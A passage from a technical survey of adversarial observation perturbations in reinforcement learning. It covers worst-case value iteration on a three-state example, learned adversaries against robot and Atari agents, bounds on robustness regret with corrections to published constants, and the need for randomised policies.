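V(\text{S1}) &= \min\{\,1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S2}),\; 0.99\,V(\text{S1})\,\},\\
V(\text{S2}) &= \min\{\,1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S2}),\; 0.99\,V(\text{S3})\,\},\\
V(\text{S3}) &= 1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S3}).
\end{aligned}$$

In the first two lines, the first entry is for the true reading and the second for the false one. The solution is 0 for S1, 99 for S2 and 100 for S3.

A false reading in either S1 or S2 reduces the agent's immediate reward by one unit. In S1, it makes the agent stay, so the adversary can repeat the lie at every later step. In S2, the lie works only once, because it makes the agent move to S3, where the adversary has to tell the truth and the agent earns one unit at every step. Lying immediately in S2 is still slightly better for the adversary than waiting, since one truthful reading before the lie would leave the agent with 99.01 instead of 99. If the adversary could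 also show S1 when the true state is S3, the worst-case value of S2 would drop from 99 to 0, even though the allowed readings in S2 would not change.

The table shows how the values settle from two different starting guesses.

| Sweeps | S1, from 100 | S2, from 100 | S3, from 100 | S1, from 0 | S2, from 0 | S3, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
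| 2 | 98.01 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 90.44 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 8.56 | 9.56 |
| 100 | 36.60 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 62.40 | 63.40 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 98.34 | 99.34 |

If both values start at 100, the value of S2 is correct after one sweep, but the value of S1 after $k$ sweeps is $100 \times 0.99^k$, which converges to 0. Each sweep accounts for only one more step of the deception, so the value of S1 is still about 37 after 100 sweeps.

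The two runs also give lower and upper bounds on the worst-case values. Raising a guess never lowers the operator's result, so a run that starts below or above those values stays on that side. In the loop, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 0 and 100 are safe starting points. The run from below is safer for a designer who has to stop early, because its estimates never exceed the policy's worst-case values.

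It is easy to stop too early, because the values can still be far off when a sweep barely changes them. In the run from 100, the hundredth sweep changes the value of S1 by only 0.37, but leaves it 36.6 too high. In general, the remaining error can be as much as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the last sweep, which is a factor of 99 here. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 therefore requires a stopping threshold of about 0.0001.

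Policy iteration, which McMahan and colleagues suggest for planning attacks, is often much faster. It starts with any adversary, solves the linear equations for the values under that adversary, and then switches each state to the reading that now gives the lowest result. In the loop, every state has a value of 100 under a truthful adversary. Lying in S1 or S2 would give 99, so the adversary switches to lying in both. Solving the equations again gives values of 0, 99 and 100, and no further switch lowers any of them.

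### The adversary's own decision process

Except for the minimum, the equation $V = \mathcal{L}V$ looks like the Bellman equation for an optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues explain the resemblance with a lemma. As long as the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment. It then faces an ordinary MDP in which the states are the true states and an action consists of showing the agent some state $\tilde{s}$. The transition probabilities average over what the agent might do on seeing it:

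$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, \tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Since the agent's action isn't part of the new process, the reward has to be an average over the actions that could have led from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\hat{R}(s, \tilde{s}, s') = -\,\frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, P(s' \mid s,a)}.$$

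This is a conditional expectation, which weights each action by how likely it is given that the world ended up in $s'$. Suppose that on some reading the agent takes action $a$ with probability 0.8 and action $b$ with probability 0.2. Action $a$ leads to $s'$ half the time, with a reward of 1 when it does, while $b$ always leads to $s'$, with a reward of 4. The agent therefore reaches $s'$ through $a$ with probability 0.4 and through $b$ with probability 0.2. Given $s'$, the probability that it took $a$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}$, and the adversary's reward is $-(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4) = -2$. Weighting by $\pi$ alone would wrongly give $-1.6$. When the reward depends only on the state and the action, the adversary's expected reward simplifies to $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,R(s,a)$, the form used in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*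 (2024).

The adversary must also respect its limits. Zhang and colleagues let it show any state but give it a large negative reward $C$ for a reading outside $B(s)$. If the agent's rewards lie between $m$ and $M$, it is enough that

$$C < \min\Big\{-M,\ \frac{\gamma m - M}{1-\gamma}\Big\}.$$

In the loop, this means a penalty of more than 100. The agent never earns more than 100, so an adversary that obeys the rules never scores below $-100$, and a single forbidden reading would lower its score by more than 100.

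The optimal policy of this MDP is the worst adversary. As in any finite MDP, it can be deterministic and stationary, so memory wouldn't make the adversary stronger as long as the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless.

The construction also works in related settings. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study teams in which each member has its own adversary and may get a different false reading of the same true state. They prove that a worst combination of adversaries exists for any fixed set of team policies, again by building an MDP. Each action in this MDP is a list of readings, one per team member, so the number of actions grows exponentially with team size. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does the same for an adversary that alters actions, and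 likewise finds a contraction whose fixed point is the value under the worst adversary.

The adversary's values are the agent's worst-case values with the sign reversed, so in the loop they are 0, −99 and −100. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) use this symmetry in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* to avoid learning the two sets of values separately. If the designer has estimated the agent's action-values $Q$ under the worst adversary, the adversary's best reading in $s$ is the $\tilde{s}$ with the lowest $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,Q(s,a)$.

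Nakanishi and colleagues prove the symmetry for a soft limit like the one in their 2024 paper, where the adversary is penalized for departing from the expected noise. The softened values include this penalty, so they are not worst-case returns. Suppose that in the loop the expected noise makes both readings equally likely in S1 and S2, and that the penalty is 0.1 per unit of KL divergence. The softened value of S1 is then about 6.9, but the agent earns practically no reward. The 6.9 is the discounted sum of the adversary's penalties for giving a false reading at every step.

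### Attackers with more options

McMahan and colleagues build a larger process, which they call a meta-MDP, for attackers who can also interfere with the state, the action and the reward. The meta-MDP divides each time step into four parts, and its state records what has happened so far within the step.

| Part | What the attacker knows | What it may replace | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
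| 1 | True state | The state | The environment produces an observation |
| 2 | State and observation | The observation | The victim chooses an action |
| 3 | State, observation and action | The action | The environment produces a reward |
| 4 | State, observation, action and reward | The reward | The environment moves to its next state |

After each step, the attacker needs to remember only the new state. It receives its reward in the fourth part of the step. This reward is a function $g(s,a,r)$, which the analyst can choose to fit the attacker's goal. Setting $g = -r$ makes the goal to minimise the victim's return, while a different $g$ might make it to have the victim copy a particular policy. If parts 1, 3 and 4 each allow only the true option, the attacker is the same as the adversary of Zhang and colleagues.

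The discount factor becomes $\gamma^{1/4}$, so that the four parts of a step together discount by $\gamma$. The reward arrives three parts into each step, which multiplies the attacker's total by $\gamma^{3/4}$ but does not change which attack is best.

McMahan and colleagues prove that any optimal deterministic, stationary policy in this process is an optimal attack. They also show that the number of states in the process grows no faster than the product of the numbers of original states, observations, actions and rewards. The three-state loop, with three possible observations, two actions and two possible rewards, gives at most $3 + 9 + 18 + 36 = 66$ states. An attacker who knows the environment and the policy can therefore plan an optimal attack in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. If reward attacks are possible, this result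 requires a finite number of possible rewards. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the policy can learn the attack from a polynomial number of interactions. Defending against false observations, however, is NP-hard.

The same approach works against a victim with limited memory if the attacker's state includes the contents of that memory. However, the computation required grows with the size of the victim's policy, written as a table with a row for every possible memory. With three possible readings, a memory of the last ten has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible contents.

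McMahan and colleagues tried their method on a ten-by-ten grid, where a victim had 20 steps to reach the goal in the opposite corner. It earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered a lava cell. Without an attack, the best policy earned 3. The attacker could interfere only in two regions at the edges of the grid. The best observation attack lowered the victim's total to −100 by repeatedly tricking it into the lava. The best action attack, which could force the victim into the lava, lowered it to −160. The best state attack, which could move the victim around the grid, kept it from the goal but lowered its total only to 0.

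### Learning the adversary

Polynomial time is useful in practice only when the states are few enough to list in a table. The state of the robot Ant has 111 coordinates, and if each could take just ten values, there would be $10^{111}$ states.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the agent's policy fixed and trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, as an agent in its own decision process. The adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a shift. The program adds the shift to the true state and, if the result lies outside $B(s)$, moves it back inside. The agent acts on this false reading, and the environment responds as usual. The program then records the true state, the shift, the agent's reward with its sign reversed, and the next true state. A standard learning algorithm uses many such records to improve the adversary.

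With this method, the adversary doesn't need to see inside the agent's network. It also learns to plan ahead, so it can lead the agent into a trap several steps away. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* gives a gradient formula for improving such an adversary. After sampling some runs, the program can compute the improvement for each state separately, much as the operator $\mathcal{L}$ minimises state by state.

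Zhang and colleagues also used a small grid to show that neural networks aren't the only source of weakness. The agent's policy was a table, computed exactly, that took it straight to its target. But an adversary that could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one made the agent run into a trap repeatedly.

For simulated robots, the learned adversary was much more damaging than earlier attacks. The table gives the average total reward over 50 runs for agents trained in the ordinary way. The "earlier attack" is the one based on learned action-values that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. The table also includes a later attack by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, with the same limits on the size of the shift.

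| Robot | No attack | Earlier attack | Learned adversary (2021) | Attack of Sun, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The earlier attack made Ant and HalfCheetah almost stop moving, while the learned adversary made them run in the wrong direction, which loses them reward. Researchers have since used such adversaries to train agents as well as test them.

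### Why a learned adversary gives only an upper bound

The worst-case value is the minimum over all allowed adversaries, so an agent's expected return under any one of them is at least that high. A low score under attack therefore proves that a policy is fragile, but if the score stays high, the attack may simply have been poor. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their learned adversary, because a neural network only approximates the solution of the adversary's decision process.

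The gap can be very large. Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested an Ant agent trained with an earlier robust method. It earned 4,292 without an attack and 2,511 under the learned adversary of 2021, which looks fairly robust. Under their own attack, with the same limits, it earned −1,296. But the older attack did more damage to the ordinary HalfCheetah agent, so neither attack is always stronger.

In the 2021 method, the adversary must learn to produce a whole false state. Sun, Zheng and colleagues instead divide the work between a "director", which learns which way to push the victim's action probabilities, and an "actor", which uses access to the victim's network to search for an allowed reading that pushes them as far as possible in that direction. They prove that an optimal director and an actor that solves its search problem exactly together form a worst adversary. In practice, both parts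 are approximate, so the victim's scores under this attack are also upper bounds on its worst-case score.

In Atari games, this division made a large difference. One Pong player won 21 to 0 without an attack. After the same number of training steps, the 2021 method had lowered the player's average score only to 20, whereas the director and actor had lowered it to −21, the worst possible score. A simple attack that planned no further than the current action lowered it to −10. So an attack with the right objective can be much weaker than a simple one if the learning problem is too hard.

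The best available upper bound on a policy's worst-case score is its lowest score under any attack the evaluator has tried. Zhang and colleagues compared robust agents this way, testing each agent against hundreds of adversaries and reporting the lowest result. Each result is an average over 50 runs, and with so many adversaries, the lowest average will probably be low partly by chance. Testing the agent against that adversary again on fresh runs removes this bias.

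A lower bound requires a different method, called certification. It usually replaces the adversary's limits with looser ones that make the minimum return easier to compute. Allowing more adversaries cannot raise the minimum, so the policy is guaranteed to achieve at least the computed return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* does this by limiting how much the adversary can change the probability distribution of the readings, instead of the readings themselves, which turns the calculation into a convex optimisation problem.

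That guarantee applies to a smoothed policy, which adds random noise to every reading before it acts. It holds for a fixed number of steps, with one perturbation budget for the whole run. The attacks in the table target unsmoothed policies and have a separate limit at each step. To bound the same worst-case value from above and below, an evaluator would have to attack the smoothed policy under the same budget as the guarantee.

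## How much can a disturbance cost a policy?

To limit what a policy can lose under every allowed disturbance, including those that nobody has tried, a designer needs a theorem. Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure the loss by the robustness regret,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,T) = J(\pi) - J(\pi,T).$$

Robustness regret compares a policy's performance with and without the disturbance, whereas "regret" in most of reinforcement learning measures how far a policy falls short of the best one. For a single starting state $s$, the loss is $V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi,T}(s)$. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) calls this loss under the worst allowed adversary the "robustness gap".

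The regret can be negative. An agent in the three-state loop that always takes the wrong action, staying in S1 and moving in S2 and S3, earns nothing. If it uses the sensor that shows the true state with probability 0.9 and each wrong state with probability 0.05, it sometimes takes the right action by accident and earns about 9.1, so its regret is about −9.1.

### The loss from one step

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also define a noise disadvantage for each true state. It is the return that the agent loses if the disturbance affects its action in $s$ and then stops:

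$$D(s) = V_\pi(s) - \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,a).$$

The formula uses the undisturbed $Q_\pi$, so it leaves out all later false readings. But the disadvantages of all states together determine the total loss exactly. To see this, write the sum in the definition as the expected reward for one disturbed step plus the discounted undisturbed value of the next state. In matrix form,

$$D = V_\pi - r_{\pi_T} - \gamma P_{\pi_T} V_\pi.$$

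The Bellman equation for the disturbed value says that $0 = V_{\pi,T} - r_{\pi_T} - \gamma P_{\pi_T} V_{\pi,T}$. Subtracting it cancels the rewards and leaves $D = (I - \gamma P_{\pi_T})(V_\pi - V_{\pi,T})$, so

$$V_\pi - V_{\pi,T} = (I - \gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1} D.$$

The entries of the inverse are discounted numbers of visits, as in the formula for the disturbed value. The total loss is therefore the sum, over all true states, of the disturbed agent's discounted visits to each state times the disadvantage there. Ying and colleagues prove the same identity in different notation, using a method they trace to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford.

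Under the best undisturbed policy, a wrong action loses one unit in every state. The sensor that is right nine times in ten causes a wrong action with probability 0.1 in S1 and 0.05 in S2 and S3, so these probabilities are also the disadvantages. The discounted visits always add up to 100, so the loss is 5 plus 0.05 for each discounted visit to S1.

| Starting state | Discounted visits to S1 | Loss | Disturbed value |
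|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3.52 | 5.18 | 94.82 |
| S2 | 2.43 | 5.12 | 94.88 |
| S3 | 2.93 | 5.15 | 94.85 |

The last column matches the values from solving the Bellman equations directly. The identity doesn't save any work, since it requires the same matrix inverse, but it shows where the loss comes from.

The number of visits to a state can matter far more than the size of the disadvantage there. When the adversary can confuse only S1 and S2 with each other, lying has a disadvantage of 1 in both states. But the agent loses 100 from S1, where the adversary can repeat the lie at every step, and only 1 from S2, where the lie works once.

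A disturbance can raise the return only if $\pi$ is suboptimal without disturbance. If $\pi$ is optimal, no action is worth more than $V_\pi(s)$, so every disadvantage is at least zero.

### A bound from the action probabilities

The identity requires the action-values and the disturbed transition probabilities, which a designer may not have. Zhang and colleagues give a bound that needs much less. It uses the total variation distance between two lists of action probabilities,

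$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|,$$

which is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. With two actions, it is the difference between the two probabilities of staying. Their Theorem 5 states that

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \underline{V}_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big),$$

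$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

So if the policy acts almost the same way on every reading that the adversary could show in place of the true one, the adversary can do only limited damage. (This is the motivation for training methods that penalise large differences.)

The proof treats the disturbed policy as a second policy in the undisturbed process and applies a 2017 theorem by Achiam and colleagues about the difference in return between any two policies. That theorem splits the difference in two:

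- The two policies collect different rewards in the same states. At each step this difference is at most $2\max|R|$ times the total variation distance.
- The two policies drift into different states. A small difference in actions at one step can affect all later steps, which is why $(1-\gamma)^2$ appears in the denominator.

Zhang and colleagues then take the second policy to be the one that results from the adversary's worst choice. In each state, its distance from $\pi$ is at most the largest distance that any allowed reading can produce.

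There is a slip in the proof. The difference in immediate rewards builds up over the whole run, so that part needs a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which Zhang and colleagues leave out. With the factor restored, the constant is

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max|R|.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the correction is only 1%, but without it the theorem is false. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes the right action. One wrong action earns −1 and sends it to a state where it earns −1 forever. The policy always takes the right action when it sees the true state, but the adversary can show it a state in which it takes the wrong action one time in a hundred. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent loses 0.079, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.06 but not the corrected bound of 0.08. As the chance of a wrong action approaches 0, the ratio of the loss to the corrected bound approaches 1, so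 no smaller constant would work for all processes.

For most processes, though, the bound is very loose. If the adversary in the loop can show any state at any time, the agent with the best policy loses its whole return of 100. The total variation distance is 1, so the bound is $\alpha = 19{,}802$, or 20,000 with the correction. For the random sensor above, the distance between $\pi$ and $\pi_T$ is at most 0.1, so the bound is about 2,000, while the true loss is about 5.

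Much of the slack comes from assuming that a wrong action is as costly as the rewards and the discount factor could ever make it. With rewards between −1 and 1, one wrong action could cost up to 200 units, while in the loop it costs 1. The maximum over states is also a problem, because a single state in which the action can flip is enough to make the total variation distance 1. Zhang and colleagues trained a player for the Atari game RoadRunner and could guarantee that 47.5% of its actions would stay the same under any allowed change to the image. The theorem therefore provides no useful guarantee for this player. But when they attacked it, its score stayed at around 44,700. (A better attack might still exist.)

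### Using the values of the actions

A lemma leads to a much tighter bound. If a quantity ranges from $m$ to $M$, its averages under any two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ differ by at most $(M - m)\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* uses this lemma for changes in transition probabilities. To prove it, subtract the midpoint of the range from the quantity. This doesn't change the difference between the averages, and the shifted quantity has absolute value at most half the range.

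Applied to the action-values in a state, the lemma limits the disadvantage there, and the identity then limits the total loss:

$$V_\pi(s) - \underline{V}_\pi(s) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_u \Big[\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(u)\,\big(\max_a Q_\pi(u,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(u,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(u)$ is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in $u$ and those on any allowed reading. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* also uses this state-by-state distance. In the loop, the distance is 1 and the action-values differ by 1 in every state, so the bound is exactly 100. A sharp reaction to false readings adds little to the bound in states where the choice of action hardly matters, whereas the theorem of Zhang and colleagues treats all states alike.

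The bound of Ying and colleagues lies between these two. It uses the value function range, the gap between the policy's best and worst state values:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi,\nu)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))\big)\Big[\gamma\big(\max_s V_\pi(s) - \min_s V_\pi(s)\big) + 2\max|R|\Big].$$

The best policy in the loop has a value of 100 in every state, so its range is 0 and the bound is 200. Ying and colleagues also show that the range is never larger than $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this maximum for the range gives the corrected constant, $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, although they don't mention that it differs from the printed one.

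They conclude that reducing the range can make a policy more robust. This is reasonable when the range is the larger part of the bound, but it isn't enough in the loop, where the best policy has the smallest possible range and the adversary can still take away all of its reward.

Adding 10 to every reward in the loop is a good test of these bounds. It raises every return by 1,000, with or without the disturbance, so the loss stays at 100.

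| Bound on the loss | Original rewards | Rewards plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the action-values | 100 | 100 |
| Ying and colleagues | 200 | 2,200 |
| Zhang and colleagues, as printed | 19,802 | 217,822 |

The last two bounds grow because they contain $\max|R|$, the largest absolute reward. Replacing $2\max|R|$ with the gap between the largest and smallest rewards would prevent this growth and also lower the bound of Ying and colleagues to 100.

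The tighter bounds require knowing the action-values, while Zhang and colleagues' constant requires only the largest reward and the discount factor. For a robot or a video game, the designer has to estimate the action-values with a neural network, and an error in the estimate can invalidate the guarantee.

### Replacing the total variation distance

Total variation is often hard to compute, so several papers replace it with the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality makes this possible:

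$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

If a policy stays with probability 0.9 on the true reading and 0.5 on a false one, the total variation distance is 0.4 and the right-hand side is 0.43, so little is lost. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, state the resulting bound as

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \underline{V}_\pi(s)\big] \le \sqrt{2}\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|\; \max_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big)}.$$

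The constant is missing the same factor as before. More seriously, the KL divergence is infinite if the policy might take an action on the true reading that it never takes on the false one. For a deterministic policy, the divergence is therefore 0 if the action stays the same and infinite if it changes. In the loop, the bound for the best policy is infinite.

Nie and colleagues train deterministic policies, so in practice they rely on the case where the bound is 0. They define a state's robust radius as the distance to the nearest state in which the policy takes a different action. If the adversary can't shift any reading that far, it can't change any action, and the loss is zero.

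This radius is hard to compute for an ordinary neural network. Nie and colleagues use a network whose score for each action is guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz, which here means that shifting every coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most $\epsilon$. The gap between the two best scores can then shrink by at most $2\epsilon$. For example, if the best action leads by 0.2, no shift of less than 0.1 per coordinate can change the agent's choice. The designer can read this guarantee directly from the network's output, but it covers only the states the designer checks.

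When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, total variation has a different weakness. Two deterministic policies that differ by a billionth of a unit have a distance of 1, because they never choose exactly the same action. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the action. If the two intended actions are a small distance $d$ apart, the total variation distance is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. The paper gives $0.8\,d/\sigma$ because its proof omits the factor of ½ in the definition. The guarantee applies to the noisy policy, so reducing the bound by adding noise makes control less precise.

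The designer can add noise to the reading instead. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* considers an adversary that shifts only the first true state, before the noise is added. The probabilities of whole runs then change by exactly as much as the probabilities of the first noisy reading, because the rest of the run follows in the same way from any given reading. This holds for total variation, KL divergence and other measures of the same family. Combined with the lemma above, it bounds the loss for any policy. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the adversary shifts the reading by 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.08, so if returns lie between 0 and 100, the shift lowers the expected return by at most 8.

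### When the reward hides the damage

All of these bounds concern reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that must also keep a second total, the safety cost, below a limit. A self-driving car, for example, might earn reward for arriving quickly and incur a cost for each collision.

In such problems, a disturbance can do serious harm even when the robustness regret is negative. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that earns the most reward within the safety limit. Any policy that earns more must break the limit, so an adversary that tricks the agent into earning more reward than $\pi^*$ also makes it unsafe. In the car example, false readings might make the car drive faster and closer to obstacles. Liu, Guo and colleagues call such an attack stealthy because anyone who monitors only the reward will see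 no sign of trouble.

They also bound the safety cost under attack. Let $L$ limit how fast the policy's action probabilities change with the reading, so that a shift of size $\epsilon$ changes them by at most $L\epsilon$ in total variation. If the cost per step is at most $C$, the limit on the total is $\kappa$, and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step, then the total cost is at most

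$$\kappa + 2L\epsilon C\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Liu, Guo and colleagues call this bound tight because the added term disappears as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. That is a weak sense of the word, and the disadvantage identity gives a smaller bound. Applied to costs instead of rewards, it leaves

$$\kappa + \frac{L\epsilon C}{1-\gamma}\Big(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

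With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = p = 1$ and $L\epsilon = 0.001$, the added cost is at most 10 by this formula and 27.9 by the original one. In both formulas, $p$ hardly matters when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because $p$ is at most 1 and is added to a term that equals 99 here. Keeping the agent away from danger therefore barely lowers either bound.

### Policies that lose nothing

Jarne Ornia and colleagues ask which policies a given kernel $T$ can't harm at all. They call a policy maximally robust if its regret is zero or less, so policies that the disturbance improves also qualify. Their Inclusion Theorem places four sets of policies inside one another:

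$$\text{constant} \;\subseteq\; \text{fixed points of } T \;\subseteq\; \text{zero disadvantage} \;\subseteq\; \text{maximally robust}.$$

A constant policy has the same action probabilities in every state. A fixed point of $T$ is a policy that the disturbance leaves unchanged, so $\pi_T = \pi$. A zero-disadvantage policy has $D(s) = 0$ in every state.

Each inclusion has a short proof. The disturbed policy in any state is a weighted average of the policy's rows. A constant policy has identical rows, so averaging doesn't change them and the policy is a fixed point. If $\pi_T = \pi$, the sum in the definition of $D(s)$ is the average of the action-values under $\pi$, which is $V_\pi(s)$, so the disadvantage is zero. If every disadvantage is zero, then by the identity the total loss is zero from every starting state.

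Simple examples show that no two neighbouring sets are the same in general:

- **A fixed point that isn't constant.** A sensor that confuses only S2 and S3 leaves the loop's best policy unchanged, although that policy acts differently in S1.
- **Zero disadvantage without a fixed point.** Add an action called "wait" that does exactly the same as "stay". A policy that stays in S2 and waits in S3 changes when the sensor confuses these states, but the change costs nothing.
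- **Maximal robustness without zero disadvantage.** Suppose the agent always starts in S2, follows the best policy, and has a sensor that errs only in S1. The disadvantage in S1 is positive, but the agent never goes there, so its regret is zero.

In the original loop, which has only two actions, every zero-disadvantage policy is a fixed point. Staying and moving never have equal value under any policy, so any change in their probabilities changes the expected value.

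The fixed points depend only on $T$, not on rewards or transitions. *Bounded robustness in reinforcement learning via lexicographic objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the earlier paper, treats the disturbance as a linear operator that turns $\pi$ into $T\pi$, so a fixed point is a policy whose columns are eigenvectors of $T$ with eigenvalue 1. If the sensor's errors connect every state with every other, directly or through a chain of confusions, the only fixed points are the constant policies. In the state where the policy is most likely to stay, the disturbed probability of staying is an average over the states that the sensor might show. This average can equal the maximum only if the policy is just as likely to stay in all of those states. The same argument then applies to each of them, and repeating it along the chain of confusions covers every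 state.

The sets also differ in convexity. A set of policies is convex if mixing the action probabilities of any two members, in any proportion, gives another member, which makes the set much easier to search. The constant policies form a convex set, and so do the fixed points, because $T\pi$ is linear in $\pi$. The two larger sets need not be convex. For example, a robot might start in a hall, where its sensor sometimes shows the lobby instead. Both places have a left and a right door, which lead to the same two rooms, and the robot stays in whichever room it enters.

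| | Door in the hall | Door in the lobby | Works in the left room | Works in the right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | left | left | always | never |
| Policy 2 | left | right | always | always |
| Equal mixture | left | left or right | always | half the time |

Policies 1 and 2 lose nothing from a false reading. Under Policy 1, the robot chooses the same door anyway, and under Policy 2, it chooses a different door but works equally well in both rooms. Under the mixture, a false reading sometimes sends the robot to the right-hand room, where it works only half the time, so both the disadvantage in the hall and the regret are positive.

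### Losing nothing and doing well

Every process and kernel has a maximally robust policy, since a constant policy always qualifies, but a maximally robust policy may earn a low return. With equally likely starting states and the sensor that is right nine times in ten, the loop's only zero-disadvantage policies are the constant ones. The best of these, staying in every state, earns 66.67. The policy that is best without disturbance loses 5.15 to the sensor's errors but still earns 94.85, about 28 more than the best zero-disadvantage policy.

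The same thing happens with simulated robots. Ying and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the observations of agents from five training algorithms. The noise hardly affected the policies from two of them, VPG and PG-CMDP. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the policies' narrow range of state values, which was narrow because the values were low everywhere. On the two-legged Walker2d, these policies earned an average of 629 and 597 without noise, compared with 3,194 for policies from the method Ying and colleagues propose.

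## Is there a best policy against the worst disturbance?

A designer usually cares less about the loss than about the worst-case value itself, and wants the policy that makes it as high as possible. An ordinary finite MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state and doesn't need to randomise. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither is guaranteed when a memoryless agent faces the worst allowed disturbance. (Whether a memory would help the agent is a separate question.)

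### When any state can look like any other

The counterexample is the three-state loop with an adversary that can show the agent any state at any time. The policy that is best without disturbance has value 0 from every state against this adversary, which can make every action wrong by showing S2 when the agent is in S1 and S1 when the agent is in either of the other two states.

The same trick works against six of the eight deterministic policies, those that stay on one reading and move on another. The other two ignore their readings. An agent that always stays earns 0 if it starts in S1 and 100 if it starts in S2 or S3. An agent that always moves goes round the loop and earns one unit every three steps, which is worth between 33.0 and 33.7 depending on where it starts.

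If the agent tosses a coin at every step, whatever it sees, the adversary can't change its behaviour, and the agent earns 50 from every state. Neither of the two deterministic policies matches this from every state, because staying earns less from S1 and moving earns less from all three states. Zhang and colleagues use this example to show that an agent may need to randomise.

The coin toss is one of many constant policies. If the agent stays with probability $p$ on every reading, its values satisfy

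$$\begin{aligned}
V(\text{S1}) &= (1-p)\,[1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S2})] + p\,[0.99\,V(\text{S1})],\\
V(\text{S2}) &= p\,[1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S2})] + (1-p)\,[0.99\,V(\text{S3})],\\
V(\text{S3}) &= p\,[1 + 0.99\,V(\text{S3})] + (1-p)\,[0.99\,V(\text{S1})].
\end{aligned}$$

| Probability of staying | S1 | S2 | S3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
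| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

Raising the probability of staying to about 0.90 increases the value of every starting state, so the coin toss is a poor choice even among constant policies. Above 0.90, the value of S1 falls while the values of S2 and S3 keep rising. The agent needs some chance of moving to get out of S1, but the same chance takes it out of S2 and S3, where it should stay. A visit to S1 lasts 10 steps on average at $p = 0.9$ and 100 at $p = 0.99$, by which time discounting removes much of the value of the later reward.

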